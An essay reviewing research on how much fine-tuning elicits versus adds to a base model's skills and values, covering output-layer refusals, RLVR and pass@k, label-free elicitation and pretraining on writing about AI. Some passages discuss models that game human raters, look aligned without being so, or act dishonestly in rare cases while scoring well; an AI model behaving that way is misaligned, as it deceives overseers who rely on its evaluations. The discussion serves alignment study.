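Raghavendra and colleagues had argued in 2024 that the superficial alignment hypothesis was at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

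P = a · D^(1/b)

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a was 19.47 and b was 7.66, so each tenfold increase in data multiplied accuracy by about 1.35. The fitted curve gives about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. It must fail eventually, because it would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples. Other tasks improved much more slowly. For coding with the same model, b was 23.43, so ten times the data raised the score by only about a tenth. Each curve was fitted to at most six dataset sizes, so it would be hard to distinguish such a flat power law from other slowly rising curves.

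They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. After 100 examples, the models had nearly stopped making formatting errors, such as leaving out the marker before the final answer. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full dataset. Donoway and colleagues predict the same order in one of their toy models, because a format contains little information and a model learns it quickly, while a capability takes longer. They therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself when measuring capability.

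Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses, using the instructions from the LIMA paper, it preferred the LIMA version's chatty answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's terse ones 0.24% of the time.

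Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that none of this contradicts the hypothesis as they define it, because C(T_δ | θ) depends on the target performance δ and can be tiny at 72% and enormous at 95%. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring performance to its maximum. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own experiments on GSM8K, half a kilobyte produced most of the improvement, and nothing they tried got far past 78.4%. Both papers are compatible with rapid early gains followed by a long period of slow improvement.

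The reply is sound, but it makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short a program must be, how high its performance must be, or how many tasks count as "many", and they say there is no principled way to choose the first two. Their measure is more useful than the hypothesis it was meant to defend. If the shortest known program grows sharply as δ rises, the base model may be near its ceiling, or there may be a shorter program that nobody has found. The known program's length is only an upper bound, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

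### Refusals from the output layer alone

The studies so far concern skills and formats. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) compared skills directly with behaviour that looks like values. They asked how much of a chat model's improvement over its base model can come from changing only the last step of the computation.

A language model passes text through many layers, the last of which produces a list of numbers, h, that summarises the text so far. An output layer, W, turns h into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the base model and trained only an adjustment to this layer, ΔW, to match the finished chat model's predictions as closely as possible. The scores became (W + ΔW)h. The adjustment can change which tokens the model picks, but not how it computes h from the text. They call whatever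 the adjustment captures superficial knowledge.

They tested Meta's Llama 2 on GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), AdvBench (harmful requests) and Toxigen (prompts meant to draw out toxic remarks about groups of people).

| Test | 7B base | 7B, new output layer | 7B chat | 13B base | 13B, new output layer | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
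| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| AdvBench, rated most harmful | 66% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxigen, toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new output layer removed all of the measured harm and toxicity. Across the two models, it recovered 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. On two other models, the safety results were similar, but the layer recovered less of the gain in mathematics, about a quarter for Mistral and under two-fifths for Qwen.

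In one example, when asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it wrote "To find the total cost" and correctly calculated the three subtotals as $204, $160 and $330, but it still got the final sum wrong, giving $894 instead of $694. The chat model gave the correct total.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that there is no reason to restrict "superficial" to the output layer. When they applied the method to an Olmo3 model on GSM8K, it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. The gap in mathematics thus comes partly from where Chen and colleagues allowed changes. Retraining the whole output layer, which has separate parameters for every token in the vocabulary, still missed much of the improvement in mathematics, whereas Morris and colleagues got most of the available improvement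 from a few hundred parameters spread through a different model.

### Easier values or easier tests

One reading of these results is that values are easier to elicit. The output layer can only use what is already in h, so if a new output layer is enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, the base model must already represent whatever the refusal depends on. On this reading, the base model already has the value, and very little has to change before its behavior shows it.

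The tests might also just be shallower. Chen and colleagues found that the base and chat models differ most in roughly the first ten tokens of a response. The new output layer almost eliminates the difference there but reduces it much less in later tokens. A refusal is more or less settled by its first few words, while a solution in mathematics can go wrong at any step. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The training questions came from the same four collections as the test questions, so the experiment tests familiar cases. In another version, the adjustment used only the base model's scores for its most likely next tokens. Chen and colleagues trained it on the 7-billion-parameter model and attached it to the larger one, and the share of responses rated most harmful still fell from 80% to zero.

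The truthfulness results favour this second reading. Telling the truth is at least as much a value as declining to help with a crime, yet on TruthfulQA the larger model closed only two-thirds of the gap. How much of the gap closes seems to depend on whether a good opening phrase can settle the task or the content must be correct throughout, and tasks that test values include both kinds. The evidence is thin, because there were only 100 test questions and the smaller model closed nearly the whole gap. TruthfulQA also tests knowledge, not just honesty. A fairer comparison with mathematics would use requests where the considerate answer depends on details, like the one about the neighbour's dog that LIMA got wrong.

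Chen and colleagues also show that fine-tuning on a small dataset does not reliably produce even the refusals. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on LIMA's 1,000 examples, nearly all of which teach a model to answer what people ask, the share of most harmful responses rose from 66% to 84% for the smaller model and from 80% to 82% for the larger. It fell to 68% for Mistral and 17% for Qwen. Prompting Llama 2 with a few well-chosen examples instead lowered the share to 7% for the smaller model and 5% for the larger. The first step of the argument from cheapness, that a small set of examples makes a model decline many harmful requests, therefore depends a good deal on the examples and the base model.

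### Scoring arithmetic and scoring values

Task complexity could be used to compare how many bits it takes to elicit values and skills, but its definition requires a scoring function. None of the three tasks that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used measures a value. GSM8K has an undisputed scoring function, because the final number is either right or wrong. They chose IFEval for the same reason, since a program can check whether a response contains commas, whereas earlier studies of instruction following had relied on human annotators or on models as judges.

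Someone would first have to supply the function for honesty or kindness, and people disagree about what it should be. A model could do the grading, as in Chen and colleagues' work on harm, but the result would then be the complexity of satisfying that grader, which might be quite different from the complexity of being harmless. The difference can be large. GPT-4o strongly preferred the version of Llama that got 85% of the problems wrong, a mistake that an answer key exposed. Values have no answer key, and if the training examples fit several value profiles, the grader would give the same marks on them whichever profile the model had learned.

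Another problem is that a program's score is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. Donoway and colleagues point out that a rule that matters for only a small fraction of inputs therefore adds little to average performance. Suppose that dishonesty is advantageous in one conversation out of 10,000. A program that made a model dishonest in those conversations and honest in all others would still score 99.99%, and the shortest program that reaches 99.9% need not handle those conversations. Giving them more weight would require identifying them first. Rare cases are also a problem in mathematics, but people can deliberately write unusual math problems and check the answers.

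## Whether reinforcement learning takes skills past the base model

Fine-tuning that adds only half a kilobyte to a pretrained model can bring out most of its ability in school mathematics. The reply to the argument from such small updates assumes that this kind of training can't take a model beyond what the base model could already do, and that skills beyond anything in human text must come from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the obvious candidate. It requires a program that can check answers but doesn't require a person who can produce them, so in principle it could teach a model skills that go beyond its pretraining text. Reinforcement learning did make Go programs better than the best human players. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether it does anything similar for language models or just makes them more reliable at what they could already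 do.

### One attempt and many

Nearly all the evidence uses pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves one problem 2% of the time and another once in 100,000 tries will almost certainly fail both on a single attempt. With 128 attempts, it has about a 92% chance of solving the first and about a 0.1% chance of solving the second.

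Nobody observes p directly. Researchers draw n answers, count the correct ones, c, and work out how often a random selection of k answers would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Two correct answers out of 128 give a pass@64 of about 75%. A test's score is the average over its problems.

If training raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If pass@k rises too, the model can also solve new problems. Whether a problem counts as new depends on k, because even a problem the model solves once in 100,000 attempts has a pass@k of 63% when k is 100,000. Results at k = 128 or 256 therefore show what the model can solve in a practical number of attempts. This matters for training too, since a training run samples only a few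 answers to each problem at a time.

### Base models catch up

Most later work responds to a comparison by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained with RLVR on school and competition mathematics. They compared each version with its base model on six mathematics tests, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem.

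The trained models did much better on the first attempt, but as k rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models overtook them on every test. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Two models from other training recipes, which do especially well on the AIME, started nearly 30 points ahead and lost that lead too. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

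On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

When k is large, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. The AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so a model guessing at random would get a problem right within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model gave valid working at least once for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On the AIME, they first removed every problem that the base model could sometimes answer without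 any working. That left 18 problems, and the curves looked much the same. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution for five out of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four out of six. These samples are tiny, but the programming results showed the same pattern, and a program hardly ever passes all of its tests by luck.

Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its much stronger R1 model, and the resulting model scored well above the original at every k. Training on the teacher's solutions had evidently enabled the model to solve new problems, as training on LIMO's may have done.

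### How much the crossing curves prove

The evidence that RLVR failed to raise the ceiling in these experiments is stronger than the evidence that it lowered it. When Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems, pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5% over 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 held-out problems, pass@1 nearly tripled to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and in those runs pass@256 fell slightly or not at all. With one of the six, Reinforce++, it ended slightly above the base model's on all three sets of problems.

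In the same runs, the six algorithms produced models that solved 24% to 28% of the held-out problems on the first try, whereas the base model could solve 69% within 256 tries. So even if RLVR only elicits what the base model can already do, it had elicited less than half of that.

The researchers also argue, less convincingly, that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model because the base model assigns it a high probability. Their measure, perplexity, is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to each token of a text. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions perplexities about as low as the lowest it gave its own. But an average over tokens can hide a single improbable but decisive step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, making one token a million times less probable raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

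Only the mathematics comparisons started from true base models. The models used for programming and pictures had already been post-trained, so those results can't locate any ceiling set by pretraining.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret, to track features as a small Qwen model was trained on mathematics. The features that grew most marked things like line breaks, new steps and arithmetic signs. Adding these features by hand, without reinforcement learning, raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%. Reinforcement learning had raised it to 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when the researchers ignored format, so the early gain came mostly from presenting answers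 in a way the grader could read.

They then took 29 GSM8K problems that another small Qwen model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, and sampled the untrained model 64 times on each. It solved all 29. This fits the view that RLVR only elicits skills the base model already has, but the untrained model found these problems fairly easy, getting them right 23.5% of the time on a single try, so the result is little evidence about problems near the limit of its ability. Another 2,000 steps of training also improved more than formatting, raising accuracy with format ignored from 30.0% to 40.8%.

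### How training loses solutions

Most of these experiments used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of answers to a problem, gives each a reward r of 1 or 0, and computes an advantage that sets how strongly training pushes that answer's probability up or down:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (sd(r) + ε)

Here sd is the standard deviation within the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from that problem, although it would have to learn from such problems to get past its current limits.

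The signal disappears quickly as the success rate falls. In the worked example, with groups of eight attempts, about 15% of groups contain a correct answer to the problem with a 2% success rate. For the one-in-100,000 problem, only about one group in 12,500 does.

Meanwhile, training on the other problems keeps changing the model. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, worked out what one small update on an answer y to problem x does to some other answer y′ to another problem x′:

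Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · K · A

Here π is the probability the model gives the answer, η is the size of the training step, and A is the advantage of y. K measures how far the two answers pull the parameters in the same direction. Penalizing a wrong answer to one problem can therefore make a right answer to another less likely, if the two answers depend on the parameters in similar ways. Nguyen and colleagues tracked correct answers that the base model had given, and found that updates on other problems increasingly reduced their probability, which they call negative interference. Problems that the base model often solved keep producing correct answers during training, so the probability of those answers recovers. For the other problems, the probability of a correct answer keeps falling because nothing raises it again. In their runs, pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps.

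*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds the losses on problems that the base model solves too rarely for a correct answer to appear in most training groups, but often enough for one to appear under heavy sampling. In a test with 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO lost some of these problems, while a version that held the model close to its original behaviour on risky problems kept the rare correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues raised pass@k during training by concentrating on problems with low success rates and penalising the loss of old behaviour. The narrowing therefore seems to come from the usual training recipe, not from reinforcement learning itself.

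### Getting a first success

If training stalls because no attempt succeeds, anything that produces a first success might help the model improve further. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this on puzzles that were very unlikely to be in the model's training data. They based the puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colours on a tape, but wrote new ones and invented a text language for describing the factories. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the factory has to accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as GGRBB, where each letter is a colour.

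A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary RLVR on 742 training puzzles did not improve it, as the advantage formula would predict. Partial credit, which rewarded a program for each test case it passed, helped at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. The last approach used partial credit only as a warm-up, then switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles it attempted. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved the whole test set.

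Such a run needs only rare successes to keep learning. Each step sampled 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.01% would have yielded a correct program about every 13 steps. The long flat phase alone took nearly 350,000 sampled programs, all for one narrow family of puzzles. LIMO, by comparison, needed 800 worked solutions to elicit a broad skill in competition mathematics.

This is one of the clearest cases of acquisition in the literature, but the skill may not have been entirely new to the base model. The factories work much like finite-state machines, which are standard material in computer science, and the model had already been through post-training.

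On a separate set of tasks, which involved writing programs to simulate bouncing balls, the trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of familiar features. They did much worse when a problem required a different kind of insight, such as recognising a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path forever.

Sun and colleagues also mention an earlier positive result. ProRL, a prolonged reinforcement learning method, extended what a model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles where its base model did poorly. They add that such evidence often comes from large mixed training sets, which makes it hard to see how a new strategy arose.

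Cai and colleagues used a teacher's solutions to get their first successes. They sampled a model 256 times on each training problem and chose 20 problems that were just within or just beyond its ability. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to those 20, applied ordinary GRPO, and repeated the cycle twice. Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by half a point. Counting each model separately, the starting models had failed 538 test problems. After training, the models could solve 226 of these, but could no longer solve 38 others that they had been able to solve before.

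Some of the starting scores look wrong, though. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt in this study, but 34.5% in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. A Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek R1 solved only 15.2%, fewer than the Qwen3-8B model without that distillation. The test may have cut off or misread many answers. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to finish in the expected form. The few solutions from the teacher also brought in outside information. The study is better evidence that a few outside solutions can restart learning than that reinforcement learning alone can take a model's skills past those of its base model.

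### Combining known steps

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to combine steps it already knows. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. For instance, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers, leaving out every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C or on a longer pattern that extends it.

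The trained model learned to use the missing patterns anyway. The base model could already write such expressions, but even with 512 times the training budget it very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them. Training mostly taught the model when to use a pattern. Models trained on three and four numbers also solved about 70% of five-number puzzles and over 40% of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. They struggled most with forms like A/(B − C/D), where the model has to commit to the division before working out the divisor.

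Qu argues that studies like these disagree because their models started from different states. Qu distinguishes three regimes: amplification (the starting model already produces whole solutions when sampled), composition-limited (it can only do the steps separately) and acquisition-limited (it can't do some of the steps at all). Yue and colleagues' comparison would then fall under amplification, while successes at combining withheld patterns would fall under the composition-limited regime.

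Qu's own experiments used two operations on a string of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 47205 into 72054, and G then turns that into 02054. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models different kinds of practice and then the same reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's pass@64, in percent, on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

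| Practice beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3.3 → 37.6 | 2.0 → 24.2 | 9.3 → 55.1 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50.0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18.0 → 48.2 | 63.3 → 99.1 | 7.3 → 32.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89.3 → 100 | 98.7 → 99.8 | 53.3 → 97.1 |

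Practicing the two operations separately was not enough for the two Qwen models but seemed to be enough for Gemma. Qu then checked the training problems and found that, before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 samples each. A success rate that low would not show up in most tests, but it was enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

The other half of the framework is less secure. Models that had practised only F and then seen 300 combined examples still failed at G on its own, yet they used G correctly inside some longer solutions. Testing steps separately can therefore miss a skill that the model has in context. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring the steps predicts anything beyond what sampling whole solutions does. These tasks also have steps that everyone can agree on, which research problems seldom do.

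He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also support the idea that combining steps is a skill of its own. They trained models to update lists, trees and other data structures. Training on sequences of operations also improved performance on single operations, but the reverse didn't reliably happen. The gap was widest on tasks that required following several branches and merging the results. There, models trained only on the single operations performed those almost perfectly but scored close to zero on the longer combined tasks. Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. A model that is right 98% of the time on each step completes 30 steps without a mistake only about 55% of the time.

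Training on combined problems also helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to the first supplied a number needed in the second. This was partly because many problems become too easy to be useful during training. Within 50 steps, a 4-billion-parameter model was getting every sampled answer right on more than half of its training problems, which provides no more training signal than getting every answer wrong. Reinforcement learning on the original problems gave this model an average of 28.1% over six tests, while the joined problems gave 31.4%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 29.2% and 39.7%. These averages are for single attempts, so they don't show whether the models learned to solve anything their base models could not.

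### New theorems and closed models

When an AI system proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, the proof cannot have been in its pretraining text, so human text does not strictly limit what a system can produce. But mathematicians build most new proofs from known techniques, and a new proof is consistent with all three of Qu's regimes. The base model might have produced the proof once in a million attempts. It might have been able to use every technique the proof needed but not to combine them, or it might have lacked a technique that later training supplied.

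Checking the proof can show whether it is correct, but not where the ability to find it came from. If the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a program can verify each step, there is little doubt that it is correct. A proof in ordinary prose is less certain until specialists have checked it.

The reply seems right that elicitation stops near a ceiling, and ordinary RLVR often stops there too. But a model can still learn a skill that is missing from human text, provided that it gets some early successes and something can check its answers. In each experiment above where a model went beyond its starting point, a program did the checking. It is a separate question whether anything could check answers about values, especially about choices that no person has faced.

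For the most capable systems, outsiders cannot tell how much each stage of training contributed. To find out, they would need to sample the base model many thousands of times on the same problems and test it on the separate steps, but companies seldom release the base models behind their leading products. After pretraining, a system may be trained further on worked reasoning, fine-tuned on another model's solutions and put through several rounds of reinforcement learning before release. It may also use tools or make many attempts before answering. The open experiments use models of at most 32 billion parameters and mostly short training runs, so their results may not apply to these systems. A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing pass@k curves for its own model after each stage.

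## How far pretraining text supplies values

The reply to the argument based on how little fine-tuning is needed also assumes that pretraining text has already given a model the values people want it to have. The evidence that a pretrained model contains knowledge of what people value is much stronger than the evidence that it tends to act on those values.

### Why a text predictor might learn human values

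In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth estimated only about a 10% chance that AI built by ordinary methods would end up sharing human values without special effort.

Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they did, so in a sense it would contain all there is to know about their values. But nobody could direct training at those values, because nothing in the simulation identifies which patterns of molecules they are. So besides predicting well, a model needs a representation of values simple enough for training to target.

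Wentworth put the chance that predictive training yields a simple representation of human values at about 70%. He expects real networks to have one because they can't track every molecule and have to summarise. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to anything far away, since noise in between wipes out its effect. A natural abstraction, in Wentworth's term, is a concept that keeps only the information that matters at a distance. "Tree" seems to be one, and many networks trained only to predict represent it with a single neuron or a simple direction in their internal activity. He thinks "human" is another, and that values are part of it in the way that a branching pattern is part of a tree.

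Wentworth thought the next step was much less likely to succeed. Suppose people rate a model's answers and training rewards high ratings. The model can get high ratings by using its existing concept of what people value, or by learning what the raters tend to approve, including their mistakes. He hoped the ratings would be accurate enough to point to the concept but too noisy for the model to learn how people had produced them. He gave this a 10–20% chance if the representation exists, and warned that there might be no dataset that meets both conditions. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%. The failure he most expected was a system optimised to look as if it worked.

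If Wentworth is right, a small dataset might be better than a large one for eliciting values. A thousand examples give a model little opportunity to learn the habits of the people who wrote them, so it may use a concept it already has, while millions of ratings would give it a better chance to model the raters. Wentworth doesn't draw this conclusion, and a small dataset would help only if the concept the model uses is the right one.

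### What GPT-4's moral judgement showed

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should lead some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to reconsider the idea that human values are too complicated for anyone to specify to a machine. He reasoned that if a model can tell people which outcomes are good or bad nearly as reliably as an average person can, developers already have something close to a specification. He stressed that he was not accusing the institute's researchers of having expected AI systems to misunderstand human values.

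Soares replied that understanding had never been the main difficulty. He had warned in an earlier paper on value learning that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. He also denied that good answers to moral questions amount to a specification of what a system should aim for. A model may know what to do when a woman in labour has to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre. But a system far better than people at getting what it aims for needs a target that is still good when pursued to extremes. People's approval is not such a target, because the system could find outcomes that look good to people but aren't. Soares estimated that choosing what to aim at is less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and he thinks getting a system to aim at anything in particular is harder.

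Barnett and Soares partly disagreed about what "human values" means. Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while Soares meant something closer to what they would settle on after long and careful reflection. Barnett asked for a concrete prediction of something in this area that people could do but models would not soon be able to do. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text up to 1990, when asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with the idea of directing them towards whatever people would want on reflection. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only indirectly.

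Barnett has also defended the step from knowing values to caring about them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he grants that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible, and simpler, that its alignment generalises well, as one might expect of a person. The comparison with a person is the weak part of the argument. Someone who always talks sensibly about right and wrong is usually fairly decent, but a language model has also learned to write convincing dialogue for swindlers. Barnett's argument about specification is stronger. If a model can recognise a bad outcome, that removes one possible obstacle to alignment, even if Soares is right that larger ones remain.

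### Getting judgements out without labels

One way to find out what pretraining has supplied is to give a model questions without answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). The base model labels a set of claims as true or false, and the method searches for the labels that best predict one another. For a set D of claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

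U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

The sum measures how well the model can guess each label from the rest, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them.

Suppose the four claims to be labelled are that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the opposite of each. Only one claim in each opposing pair can be true. Labels that favour both honesty and correct code fit a single idea of harmlessness, so each makes the other easier for the model to guess. Labels that favour honesty and cheating would fit no idea the model is likely to have. The search begins with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, to avoid getting stuck.

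Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 base models on the resulting labels. The table compares their accuracy (in percent) with that of two other groups of models, one fine-tuned on labels from people or answer keys and the other on labels from GPT-4o.

| Task | People or answer key | ICM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
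| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

By this test, pretraining had supplied the ability to judge both mathematics and helpfulness. The helpfulness score is lower, and guessing would get 50%, but people often disagree about which reply is better. The correct answers were the majority verdicts of four people, while each human training label came from one person, which may be why ICM did better than the human labels.

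The blog task complicates the other half of the reply, because text can supply some superhuman skills when the evidence is spread over more writing than anyone could read. Five people who tried the task were right 60% of the time, and the base model did better, although it had learned from ordinary human writing.

Wen and colleagues also trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. For one, ICM labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. For the other, people supplied labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. The researchers used each set of labels to train a reward model, which then scored the assistant's responses during 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

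This rare direct comparison seems to suggest that values need less outside help than skills. But the researchers suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code, where careful people can usually get the answer right. Another Anthropic reward model graded the responses, so a high safety score means that that model rated the assistant's responses as safe. The comparison doesn't show what the assistant would do when unsafe behaviour was advantageous.

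ICM fails when the intended concept is not salient to the model. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in what the model had learned about good poems favours the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) helps explain why. It describes the most coherent set of behaviours as the one with the shortest description when the pretrained model serves as the code, much as text that a model can predict takes few bits to send. Pretraining gives some concepts short descriptions and others long ones, and the search finds those with short descriptions. A value that matters to only a few people, or that nobody has yet written about, may need explicit examples.

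### When another concept stands out more

Label-free methods can pick up a more prominent concept instead of the intended one, even when the model knows the intended concept well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They asked for factual accuracy, but nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning. Most methods also lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on maths problems when the researchers added a line in which a character agreed with one of the solutions. Adding extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods.

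They also mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give confident answers on the maths and uncertain ones on the politics, but every method they tried gave about equally confident answers on both. None of these tests used ICM, which takes a lot of compute to run. The closest substitute repeatedly labels examples and feeds the labels back into the prompt, and earlier work had found it about as accurate as ICM. This substitute failed on the PolitiFact statements but did better than the other methods on a task about rude online comments.

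For values, the worry is that what people approve of, or what sounds considerate, may stand out more in text than what is good for them. The two usually go together, so an ordinary test would not show that a model was following the wrong one. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model interprets a principle as intended.

### Many sets of values in one model

Pretraining text also supplies more than one set of values. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) used ICM to infer what different groups believe. For each of 13 countries, a base model filled in answers to survey questions, and a chat model then used those answers as examples when predicting the country's most common answer to other questions. The chat model was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples came from the real survey.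 For American Democrats, Republicans and independents, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When the researchers scrambled the inferred answers so that they were just as accurate but less coherent, the chat model's score dropped by about eight points for both the countries and the political groups.

The method did worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. When Mahbub and colleagues added real answers to the four questions the model was least certain about, accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%. With answers to four randomly chosen questions instead, it was 42%. The researchers think the model had read too little about such populations. This is plausible for Nigeria but not for Britain, which English-language text covers extensively.

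Where text about a country is scarce or one-sided, a model may supply values from elsewhere. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* examines how a 2021 base version of GPT-3 summarised laws, speeches and philosophical works from various cultures. The model presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, a common view in American gun debates.

A model that can answer as either a Democrat or a Republican knows both sets of values, but it can't consistently act on both. Something other than the pretraining text has to determine which set it should follow.

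### Reading about AI

Human text, from science fiction to safety research, also describes how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects what a model does. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text filtered to remove most writing about AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. One of these two got documents in which AI systems behaved well when the stakes were high, and the other got documents in which they behaved badly.

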